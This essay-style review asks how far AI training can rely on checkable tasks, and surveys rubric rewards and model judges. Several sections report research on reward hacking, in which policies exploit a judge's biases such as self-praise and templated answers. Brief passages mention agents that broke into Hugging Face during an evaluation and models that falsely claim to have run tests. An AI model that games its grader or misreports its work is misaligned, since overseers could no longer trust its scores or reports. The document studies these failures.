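Preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests, can make checking easier, but sometimes it covers only some of the possible answers. If the request is to name a Dutch footballer, for example, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers but not the obscure ones.

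Wei's *verifier's law* states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in proportion. He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. By "easy to verify" he means five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely.
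5. The check can rank solutions by quality, rather than only pass or fail them.

AlphaEvolve worked on a problem with all five properties, which was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years. Willison (2025) quotes a similar list from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. The system must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each. The diet meets none of these conditions. Karpathy expects AI to advance quickly on verifiable tasks, possibly beyond the best experts, and to lag on creative and strategic ones.

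The law is hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". If a checkable task resists every attempt, a defender can call it impossible, so a fair test needs a task with a known solution. The film line in the experiment by Clay and colleagues is such a task, and with partial credit it has all five properties. Still, the model that started at a 0.0% success rate stayed there. This result counts against strict proportionality and suggests that base-model coverage belongs on the list of properties. It doesn't refute Wei's long-run prediction, because a few examples of the line would have given the model a start, but nobody has such examples for a beyond-human task.

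Rapid progress on tasks that are hard to verify would also count against the law. Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. He also notes that a benchmark without those properties would have difficulty becoming popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so a high success rate on easy-to-check tasks doesn't establish that ease of checking was the cause.

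*Benchmarking Real Work* describes the same selection in HCAST, a set of software tasks used to estimate time horizons. Tasks that are hard to grade rarely get into such sets, although long projects probably contain many of them. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* adds that a task may look unverifiable today partly because of what current models are good at. If models improved as quickly on poorly checked work as on well checked work, the law would lose most of its support.

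### Why checking is hard

"Hard to check" covers several different obstacles. Some of them yield to money or patience, and others do not.

| Obstacle | Example | What money or time can do |
|---|---|---|
| Checks are costly | Testing a new alloy in a laboratory | Money buys more checks, and cheaper equipment may make the task checkable |
| Outcomes come late | A thirty-year economic forecast | Waiting gives an answer, but money rarely brings it forward |
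| The goal is unclear | "Make our website feel more modern" | Questions and drafts can clarify the goal |
| Experts disagree | Whether a research programme is promising | New evidence may settle factual disputes |
| Values conflict | How to share the cost of pensions between young and old | A vote can settle what to do, but not which answer is correct |
| Nobody observes the effect | A discouraging letter that stops someone from applying for a job | Experiments can measure average effects, but not what would have happened in one case |

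The claim that developers can make tasks checkable is strongest for tasks that take a lot of effort to check. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes a way to reduce that effort for software. An engineer saves the state of the code and a rough plan before starting a piece of work. Afterwards, an AI system turns this record into a precise task with grading conditions. Because the engineer has just done the work, they can review those conditions with much less effort than a stranger could. This also helps with unclear goals, because by then the engineer knows what the plan should have said.

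Outcomes that arrive late are a problem even when everyone agrees on how to read them. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out the common argument that even peer review often can't show how much a research idea will matter, so the idea can be judged only by its effect on the world over time. If each judgement takes five years, ten rounds of training that each depend on judgements of the previous round will take fifty years.

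Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, instead divides tasks by whether human judgement is itself the standard. He expects language models to make checking easy when it is, as with whether readers find a paragraph clear, but expects checking to stay hard when the answer depends on facts about the world, as with whether a medicine works. On this view, some subjective tasks are easier to check than some factual ones. This helps less with beyond-human outputs that people can't recognise as better.

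Many tasks are hard to check by machine for several reasons at once. The results of a pension reform take years to appear, forecasts of them are disputed, and people's values conflict. It would also be hard to know what would have happened without the reform. More analysis would improve the forecasts but would not settle what is fair.

### Counts based on occupations

The closest thing to a measurement of the checkable share comes from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026). The paper used a language model to rate 17,951 task statements from O\*NET, a United States government database of occupations, for how easily developers could train AI on the tasks by reinforcement learning. The model first set aside tasks that need a physical body, which made up 43.9% of those with valid scores. It then scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how cheaply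 software could simulate the task and how easily someone could verify the result.

A verification score of 1 means that there is no finished product to inspect and that only rare experts could judge the work, and they would disagree. A 10 means that a program could fully judge it. The digital tasks averaged 5.2. A quarter scored 3 or lower, and the upper quartile was 7, so at most a quarter scored 8 or more. That is at most about 14% of all tasks, digital and physical.

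The share of digital tasks that counts as checkable depends heavily on the threshold. The median score was 5, so at least half of the tasks score 5 or more. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 therefore raises the checkable share from at most a quarter to at least half. Premise 3 would fail for this list at a threshold of 8 and might pass at 5, and the data give no reason to prefer either threshold.

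Even a score of 8 does not mean that a suitable program exists, because the researchers told the model to allow for AI judges, grading by rubric (a list of weighted criteria), and methods that might plausibly arrive within five years. These allowances probably raise the scores. Excluding physical tasks, on the other hand, may lower the count of checkable tasks, since a camera can often confirm that a dish is clean. The researchers excluded such work because they were studying training in software, not because it is hard to check.

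Their overall index is even further from a measure of checkability, because it weights all eight properties equally. A task that scores 1 for verification and 9 on everything else gets an index of 78 out of 100, above the average of 76 for data entry keyers, the highest-ranked occupation. The index still separates some kinds of work sensibly. Proofreaders and payroll clerks rank near the top, while musicians and chief executives, whose work has subjective standards of success, rank lower than they do on older measures of exposure to AI.

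Two other language models produced similar rankings, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they may share the same mistakes. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scored 19,265 O\*NET statements on a related question, how much of each task is carrying out work rather than evaluating it. AI coders that didn't know the occupation closely reproduced the scores (correlation 0.924), but human raters varied so widely that the study concludes no individual task has a single correct value.

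Occupational lists also count every statement equally, whether it describes ten minutes of work a month or most of a working week. And they describe jobs that people already do, whereas a list of what people want from beyond-human systems would include theories and disease cures that no employee has ever had the task of finding.

### Counts based on use

Records of what people ask AI systems to do are closer to actual demand, but researchers have mostly sorted them by subject rather than by how anyone could check the result. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's study of ChatGPT found that common work activities included thinking creatively, recording information, and making decisions and solving problems. The last category could include both solving a sudoku, which a machine can check, and deciding whether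 to divorce, which it can't. Somerstep and colleagues also sorted about 1.7 million public ChatGPT conversations and classed 47% as related to work, but that figure doesn't show how many of the results a machine could check.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024. People mostly wanted to learn, communicate, write, or teach and explain. The researchers also examined how often the AI completed the user's task, and they cite a test of how well people agree on this. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the people judging scored only 0.25, so whether an ordinary chat succeeded is often a matter of judgement.

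Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) is more useful because it sorts conversations by what they produce. It covers conversations with Claude in Anthropic's chat product and in Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks. About a third produced conversational outputs such as explanations and guidance, about another third produced written products such as reports and presentations, and about a sixth produced code and technical work.

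By these figures, about a sixth of use is checkable if only code and technical work counts, and about a third if everything outside the conversational and written categories counts. Most of this use is checkable only if a good part of the explanations, guidance and documents is too. Neither share is a strict bound, since a program can't judge how a website looks and some explanations can be checked against an answer key. The figures also leave out Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which would raise the share of code.

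Other counts of the same company's users produce different figures. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts coding at 35% of use on Claude.ai in February 2026. That figure is based on the kind of work rather than the output, so an explanation of a bug could count as coding in February and as an explanation in June. The February sample covers a single week, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026).

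Shares of use can also change when what a machine can check stays the same. Between August 2025 and that week, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% among developers who connect to the model directly, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. Programmers had been moving to other products, and a television advertising campaign had brought in more casual users. Computing and mathematical occupations make up roughly 30% of Claude's use and 4% of employment in the United States.

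Another bias favours premise 3. People bring models the tasks that models do well, and developers have trained models heavily on code and mathematics because programs can check them. Some of the demand in the logs therefore results from checkability. The logs also omit requests that people have given up making or never thought to make.

### Expert-judged work and the "verifiable share"

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and human graders judge how often a model's work is as good as an expert's. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026, though AI's effect on the economy remained muted. OpenAI needed people to compare the outputs, which is also how preference data are produced. This suggests that such work is hard to check by machine, which counts against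 premise 3.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* comes closer to a method that could estimate how much wanted behaviour machines can check. It lists more than sixty tasks involved in AI research before examining which ones existing measurements cover, which helps readers avoid mistaking the easiest tasks to measure for the whole job. But its 0-to-5 ratings measure how far current systems automate each task. Someone would still have to rate the same tasks for the cost and accuracy of the available checks.

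*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses the phrase "verifiable share" in a different sense, to mean the part of AI output that people can afford to verify. The paper compares the cost of having an AI system do a piece of work with the cost of having a person verify it. If a system drafts 1,000 contracts a day and a firm can pay its lawyers to check 20 of them, the verifiable share is 2%, even if a lawyer could check any one of them perfectly well.

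That share can fall when the system produces more, even if every task stays as checkable as before. If the number of drafts doubles and the legal budget stays the same, the share drops to 1%. Catalini and colleagues also present the share as a quantity in an economic model, not as a measurement of what programs can check.

There is no sound estimate of how much wanted behaviour can be checked by machine, so people rely on impressions, and these conflict. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post comparing its author's outlook with that of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, one participant is amused that so many clever people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers.

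### Honesty and restraint within a checkable task

Even a good estimate of how many tasks a machine can check would be misleading, because it would classify each whole task as checkable or not. A model that fixes a bug and passes every test may also have told the user that it ran a test it never ran, changed a file the user asked it to leave alone, or used a password it found in the code. People want honesty, respect for instructions and restraint in nearly every task, and classifying the bug fix as checkable treats these as checkable too, even though the tests don't check them.

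Programs can check some of this conduct. One can compare the model's claims about its tests with a log of the commands it ran, and another can confirm that a protected file hasn't changed. But someone has to foresee a violation to write a check for it, and restraint largely concerns violations that nobody foresaw. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on an evaluation with an automatic scorer, so a count of checkable tasks would have included theirs.

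### Two projects taken apart

A single project usually contains both kinds of work. An Epoch AI staff member asked Claude Code to rebuild the interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The memo in the second row, which advises a minister on whether to raise the pension age, is an invented example.

| Project | What a program can check | What someone has to judge |
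|---|---|---|
| Web page for an economic model | Its predictions match those of the official version; every requested graph and setting is present; it loads in common browsers | Whether a newcomer can follow the graphs; whether the documentation explains the right things |
| Memo on the pension age | The figures match official tables; the costs add up; every cited law exists; each requested option has an estimate | Which options deserve attention; whether the assumptions about when people retire are plausible; how to weigh the young against the old |

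Claude Code's page worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the official ones, and it lacked a feature for comparing settings. A program could have found both faults because there was an official version to compare against. When Epoch AI built the original, its staff had to decide without a reference answer which equations described the economy well enough.

The same staff member also had Claude Opus 4.5 write an article about a set of forecasts. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions, faults that a program could catch too. The draft also explained one surprising result with claims it didn't justify, and its prose was stiff. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, the article had graphs but still had so many small errors that the staff member preferred to start again. A memo could fail in the same way after passing every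 check in the table, and its reader might have less time to notice.

### When the judged steps set the limit

Counting the checkable parts of a project also gives a poor idea of how much better checks would improve it. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of them necessary. A model gets each of eight checkable steps right 99% of the time and each of two judged steps right 70% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole project succeeds with probability

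$$0.99^8 \times 0.70^2 \;\approx\; 0.45$$

Making the eight checkable steps perfect raises this from about 45% to only 49%, although they are 80% of the steps, while making the two judged steps perfect raises it to 92%.

The steps may not be independent. If the same misunderstanding of the client's aim ruins both judged steps whenever it ruins one, they succeed together 70% of the time and the project succeeds 65% of the time. Perfecting the checkable steps then raises the project's success rate to 70%, which is higher than if the steps were independent but still limited by the judged steps.

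Somerstep and colleagues found a similar gap between steps and whole tasks when they tested an AI agent on almost 5,000 simulated office scenarios. The agent averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended workflow, and it made about 60% of the required software calls correctly. It scored well on every measure in only a small proportion of the scenarios. A language model did the grading, so the exact figures are uncertain.

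Results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index may also differ partly because the Remote Labor Index is built from whole, complex freelance projects. The agents its creators tested in 2025 could automate fewer than 3% of those projects. Somerstep and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to each benchmark's creators having designed their own tasks.

Improving one step can also make another step the hardest. Epoch AI's staff used to prepare questions before recording a podcast. If a model wrote better questions than they do, the difficult part would become understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-ups during the conversation.

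For ordinary work, a developer can hand the judged steps to a person. If that person gets each of the two right 95% of the time, the ten-step project succeeds 83% of the time. Relying on a person may not be possible on a beyond-human task, because people may be unable to tell better output from worse in some of the judged steps.

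## Replacing the check with rubrics and model judges

If no program can check a task and people can't check it millions of times, developers can have another language model grade the outputs. Like a verifier, this *model judge* scores each output as the policy produces it. If its grades are good enough, developers could train models to give medical advice or write stories much as they train them to solve equations. Premise 3's claim that developers can make tasks checkable would then cover far more than code and mathematics.

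### Comparing an answer with a reference

The smallest change to RLVR keeps the reference answers but relaxes the comparison. Suppose a question asks why iron rusts faster in salt water, and the reference answer is that dissolved salt helps the water carry current, which speeds up the reaction. No program can recognise every correct way of putting this, but a model judge can decide whether a new answer means the same thing as the reference. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, point out that this method needs a strong judge, keeps a second model in memory throughout training, and lets the policy exploit the judge.

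Equivalence is too strict a test for longer answers, since two good replies to a patient rarely make all the same points. The judge can instead grade each answer from 1 to 10 against the reference.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, use a language model only before training starts. The model picks out the key points of each reference answer and a few keywords for each point, then writes short programs that check features such as length and layout. During training, ordinary code runs these checks and looks for the keywords. The score for a key point is the number of keywords that the reference and the new answer share in the same order, divided by the length of the longer keyword list. If the reference has "salt", "ions" and "current" and the new answer has only "ions" and "current", the score is 2/3. This method is quick and consistent, but it takes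 marks off an answer for using "charged particles" instead of "ions" and gives full marks for content to the claim that salt, ions and current have nothing to do with rust.

### The likelihood of the reference as a reward

Zhou and colleagues' own method, VeriFree, needs neither a judge nor keywords. It splits an output into reasoning $z$ and a final answer $y$. The model writes the reasoning, a program pastes in the reference answer $y^*$, and the reward is the probability that the model would have given $y^*$ at that point. If only one string counts as correct, this has the same average as the verdict of an exact-match verifier:

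$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

Suppose a line of reasoning leads to the reference answer 60% of the time. A verifier scores it 1 or 0 depending on which answer the model samples, while VeriFree scores it 0.6 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's scoring makes the training updates less noisy.

The equality fails when there are several correct wordings. If the reference is "heart attack" and the model outputs "heart attack" 30% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 65% of the time, it is right 95% of the time but its reward is only 0.3. In practice, this made little difference on short answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subject areas, a small Qwen model's score rose from 33.3% to 46.9% with VeriFree and to 47.0% with a specialised model judge.

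Long answers are harder because their probability is a product over many word fragments. If the model gives each of 100 fragments a 90% probability, the whole answer's probability is about 0.003%. *RLPR* (2025) therefore uses the probabilities of the individual fragments, which don't shrink with length. Jiang and colleagues object that the tests of both methods used answers of only about ten words. They tried several rewards on 10,000 open-ended prompts with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. RLPR's reward averaged 27.5 on five benchmarks, barely above the 26.7 from fine-tuning on the reference answers. A reward model reached 28.8, a judge with a rubric 28.3, and their own keyword method 31.1. Language models graded some of these benchmarks.

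*DARL* (2026) describes rewards of this kind as relying on the assumption that capable models can evaluate their own outputs consistently. That assumption is least likely to hold on questions near the limit of the model's ability.

A reference also limits how far training can improve answers. In the example with answers P, Q and R, suppose the reference is Q, the best answer anyone has written. The policy that maximises VeriFree's reward always gives Q, because any probability placed on R reduces the probability of Q. A judge that compares answers with Q might be more lenient, but Q provides little evidence of whether R's differences are improvements. As with an answer key, any gain beyond the references has to come from reasoning that transfers to other questions.

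### Scoring one answer with a rubric

A rubric, with its list of weighted criteria, leaves the wording of a good answer open. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models in medicine and science. Each prompt has its own list of criteria. A model judge sets $c_j(x,y)$ to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and to 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

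$$s(x,y) \;=\; \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

With a single criterion that a program can check, this is RLVR.

Suppose someone asks whether their grandmother, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can have ibuprofen for a headache. The criteria below are invented, but the weights come from Gunjal and colleagues: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

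| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 1.0 | Yes |
| Advises against ibuprofen unless her doctor agrees | 1.0 | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative | 0.7 | Yes |
| Names a sudden, severe headache as a warning sign and says to seek urgent care for it | 0.7 | No |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids claiming that a low dose of ibuprofen is safe | 0.9 | Yes |

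The answer scores $3.9/4.6$, or 0.85. It lost marks because it said only to seek urgent care "if things get worse". A careless judge might accept that and give a score of 1. Suppose the answer also claims that paracetamol is safe in any amount, which is false and dangerous. No criterion mentions this, so even a perfect judge would give 0.85.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria each. The researchers set the weights by hand. In another version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single grade from 1 to 10. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on some prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested on others.

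| Reward during training | Score on 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a model's rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Judge uses the doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a model's rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |

A model that is given a good answer can therefore write rubrics about as useful as the doctors' own, but without that answer its rubrics lead to scores about four points lower. However, the same inexpensive OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged answers both in training and in the main tests, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would look better than it was. This is less of a concern for a separate improvement of up to 7% on difficult multiple-choice science questions.

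Rubrics can also add to an existing check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise unsound steps, which a check on the final answer would miss.

### Trained graders for written proofs

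Unsound steps matter most in proofs, because the argument is itself the answer. If a model could reliably grade proofs written in ordinary prose, developers could check them without translating them into Lean. To build such a grader, developers can collect machine-written proofs, have mathematicians mark them, and train a model to predict the marks and point out the errors. The grader then scores new proofs during reinforcement learning.

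The mathematicians' marks have the same limit as comparisons between outputs, because they cover only the kinds of proof that the mathematicians marked. A grader that has seen many competition proofs may overlook the mistakes typical of a 200-page argument in number theory. Training would then favour proofs with mistakes the grader tends to miss. Even a small mistake can matter, as when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single wrong sign.

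Developers can test the grader independently on some proofs, which they can't do on medical advice or letters of condolence. When a theorem has a Lean version, they can compare the grader's verdict with the proof checker's, even if nobody had proved the theorem before.

### Where human judgement enters

None of these methods removes human judgement. They put it in different places, and they treat an answer better than any person's differently.

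| Method | Source of human judgement | Reward for an answer better than any person's |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | The reference, and the judge's own training | Uncertain, since the answer differs from the reference |
| Likelihood of a reference | The reference | Low unless the wording is nearly the same |
| Rubric | The criteria, the weights and the judge's own training | Full marks if it meets every criterion, but no more than a merely adequate answer gets |
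| Trained proof grader | The mathematicians' marks | Full marks if the grader can follow the new argument |

Most judges are released chat models that were trained on preferences, so their ratings of helpfulness depend partly on earlier comparisons between outputs. In several of these studies a language model also wrote the references or the criteria, so human judgement entered only through that model's training.

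### How a small bias grows during training

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise:

$$s(x,y) \;=\; r(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

The bias $B$ is whatever the judge rewards apart from quality, such as length or flattery. If the noise averages out to zero, putting this score into the earlier decomposition gives

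$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; \text{optimisation gap} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[B] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[B]$$

A judge's bias does harm when it favours the learned policy's outputs over the best policy's, and training increases this bias. Overrating every answer by the same amount is harmless because the last two terms cancel.

Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that praises itself, and one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers does so. The average bias is 0.0005, so a test on the starting model's answers would almost certainly miss it. If training makes 90% of answers praise themselves, the average bias rises to 0.45, even though the judge hasn't changed, because self-praising answers are now 900 times as common as in the test. That factor of 900 is the coverage ratio again, with the judge's test answers in place of the compared ones. A judge can score new outputs,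 but its accuracy on familiar ones doesn't guarantee that those scores are right.

General-purpose judges have read far more than the pairs in any preference dataset, so they may well judge an unfamiliar answer correctly, but how often they do so has to be tested by experiment. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with two judges, one of which added a bonus for a chosen feature: certain words, a particular layout, words of blessing, or self-praise. They tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

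Exploitation began anywhere between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature already correlated with good answers, because training for quality then made the feature more common too. On the instruction-following dataset, the policy started exploiting the favoured words at step 116 but self-praise only at step 478. It never learned to exploit blessings in that dataset or the special layout in HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the rarity of both features, which would fit Egashira and colleagues' finding that rare triggers faded. Training can reinforce a shortcut, like a correct answer, only if the base model already has some coverage of it.

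Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. The "clean" judge is also a language model, so it has its own biases, which this design can't separate from quality.

### Errors by the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the biases that judges already have. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, grading its answers against rubrics. A panel of three frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in grades had to come from the judges.

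Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each. Every 25 training steps, the team counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
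| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. These figures are conservative because all three panel members had to disagree. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate of false progress again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

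Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the false credits, the answer met only part of a criterion, as in the warfarin example. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in the rest it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B's steady rate is encouraging for rubric training, but the comparison covers only 7-billion-parameter policies, which were much weaker than the judge.

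In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on benchmarks the policy had not trained on. GPT-4o-mini judged the training outputs of the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded its answers every 20 steps. On a difficult part of HealthBench, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A constant difference in strictness can't explain why one judge's scores fell as the other's rose. Late in training, the answers had turned into templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports Claude's lower scores, though Claude's errors might have grown as the answers changed.

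Stopping training early as a precaution requires a signal for when to stop, and the training judge's score doesn't provide one. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They sample answers from the policy while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely it is to give those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. Within each run, the signal's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

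Three of these papers (Gunjal et al., Mahmoud et al. and Yang et al.) come from Scale AI and share some authors and judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues work elsewhere and reproduced exploitation with a different method, so one team's set-up is unlikely to explain the basic finding.

### Criteria missing from the rubric

A better judge can't enforce a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this separately by comparing answers from before and after training in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

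On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' scores for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. A stronger training judge reduced the loss in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. Even in science, the judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on only 37.6% of prompts.

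A likely reason is that it's easier to list what an answer should contain than everything it should avoid. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer had to include, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and that they haven't yet tested whether changing the weights would prevent the decline.

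The verdict of "worse" in the comparison without a rubric came only from language models. Still, these judges preferred the shorter answers, which is notable because Wang, Hao and colleagues list a preference for long answers among the known biases of model judges.

The missing criterion is a specification gap, like the one in the coding tests that let a wrong function through. In a coding task, a program can reveal the gap by running a longer test suite, but for medical advice, a person or model has to read the answers and notice what is wrong.

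### Repairing a rubric before training

A rubric is at least explicit, so anyone can read it and add a line about paracetamol doses, whereas nobody can open a reward model and find the rule that favours long answers. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for missing lines. One model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. For a question about the capital of France, the first rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia, and the revised rubric did not.

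They tested the rubrics on existing pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, unrepaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, the best earlier method 74.0%, and repaired rubrics 77.1%. Most of the gain depended on having the first model write actual bad answers. When it only described possible defects, the repaired rubrics averaged 71.7% and did worse than the unrepaired ones on two of the nine sets, probably because some of the suspected defects were not real.

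Training with repaired rubrics also gave better policies, but the advantage was smaller for the stronger of the two starting models. A 3-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 15.6% to 18.2% with unrepaired rubrics and to 24.3% with repaired ones. A newer 4-billion-parameter model rose from 40.0% to 41.7% with unrepaired rubrics and to 42.4% with repaired ones. GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons, and nobody tracked exploitation during training, so the evidence that repairing rubrics prevents it is indirect.

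Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric. The procedure can also repair only defects that this model recognises. The model can easily catch a false claim about Paris, but it might miss a subtle flaw in a new theory of inflation in every round.

### Changing the criteria during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues keep the rubric as written but randomly leave out some of its criteria at each training step. Suppose two answers each lead their group by one weighted point. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second gets 0.2 from each of five. If each criterion has an even chance of dropping out, both answers lead by 0.5 on average. But the first answer's lead is always 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second's has a standard deviation of 0.22. The reward for being broadly better is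 therefore steadier than the reward for exploiting a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

Leaving out about half the criteria raised Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. Scores still declined, but more slowly. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Leaving out 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than leaving out none. The method also can't supply criteria missing from the original rubric.

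An independent test of the idea gave mixed results. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) dropped criteria at random while training a model to write stories. Its win rate against the starting model rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark, but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

Their own method starts training with one criterion and adds the next every 100 steps. Each new criterion takes half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. They chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion such as plot coherence, overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined, even as the score on that criterion kept improving.

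The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, and it compares outputs instead of grading them one at a time. In a group of eight stories, a story scores 5/7 on a criterion if it beats five of the other seven. A fixed preference dataset can't provide these comparisons, because they are between the policy's current outputs. Human judgement enters through the hand-written criteria and any preferences used to train the starting model.

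Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories. They preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that people find the results better, but it doesn't show that the method beats ordinary rubric training, because the annotators compared only the trained and starting models. The evidence for that comes from model judges, which preferred the new method's stories 71.4% of the time. On HealthBench, the new method improved on the starting model by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the standard rubric method and 13.5% with a separate rubric for each prompt.

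### Whether judging is easier than writing

Motwani and colleagues attribute their success to a gap between producing and judging. Many readers can recognise a gripping story but couldn't write one, and a model may likewise be better at judging its outputs than producing them. To test this, they had a model write several stories for a prompt and pick the best through pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single random attempt more than half the time, even with only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

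This is a modest version of the claim. The paper's definition of a gap requires only that the chosen output be better on average than a random one, so any judge that picks from its own samples better than chance will pass. The test doesn't show that a model can judge stories that are much better than its own.

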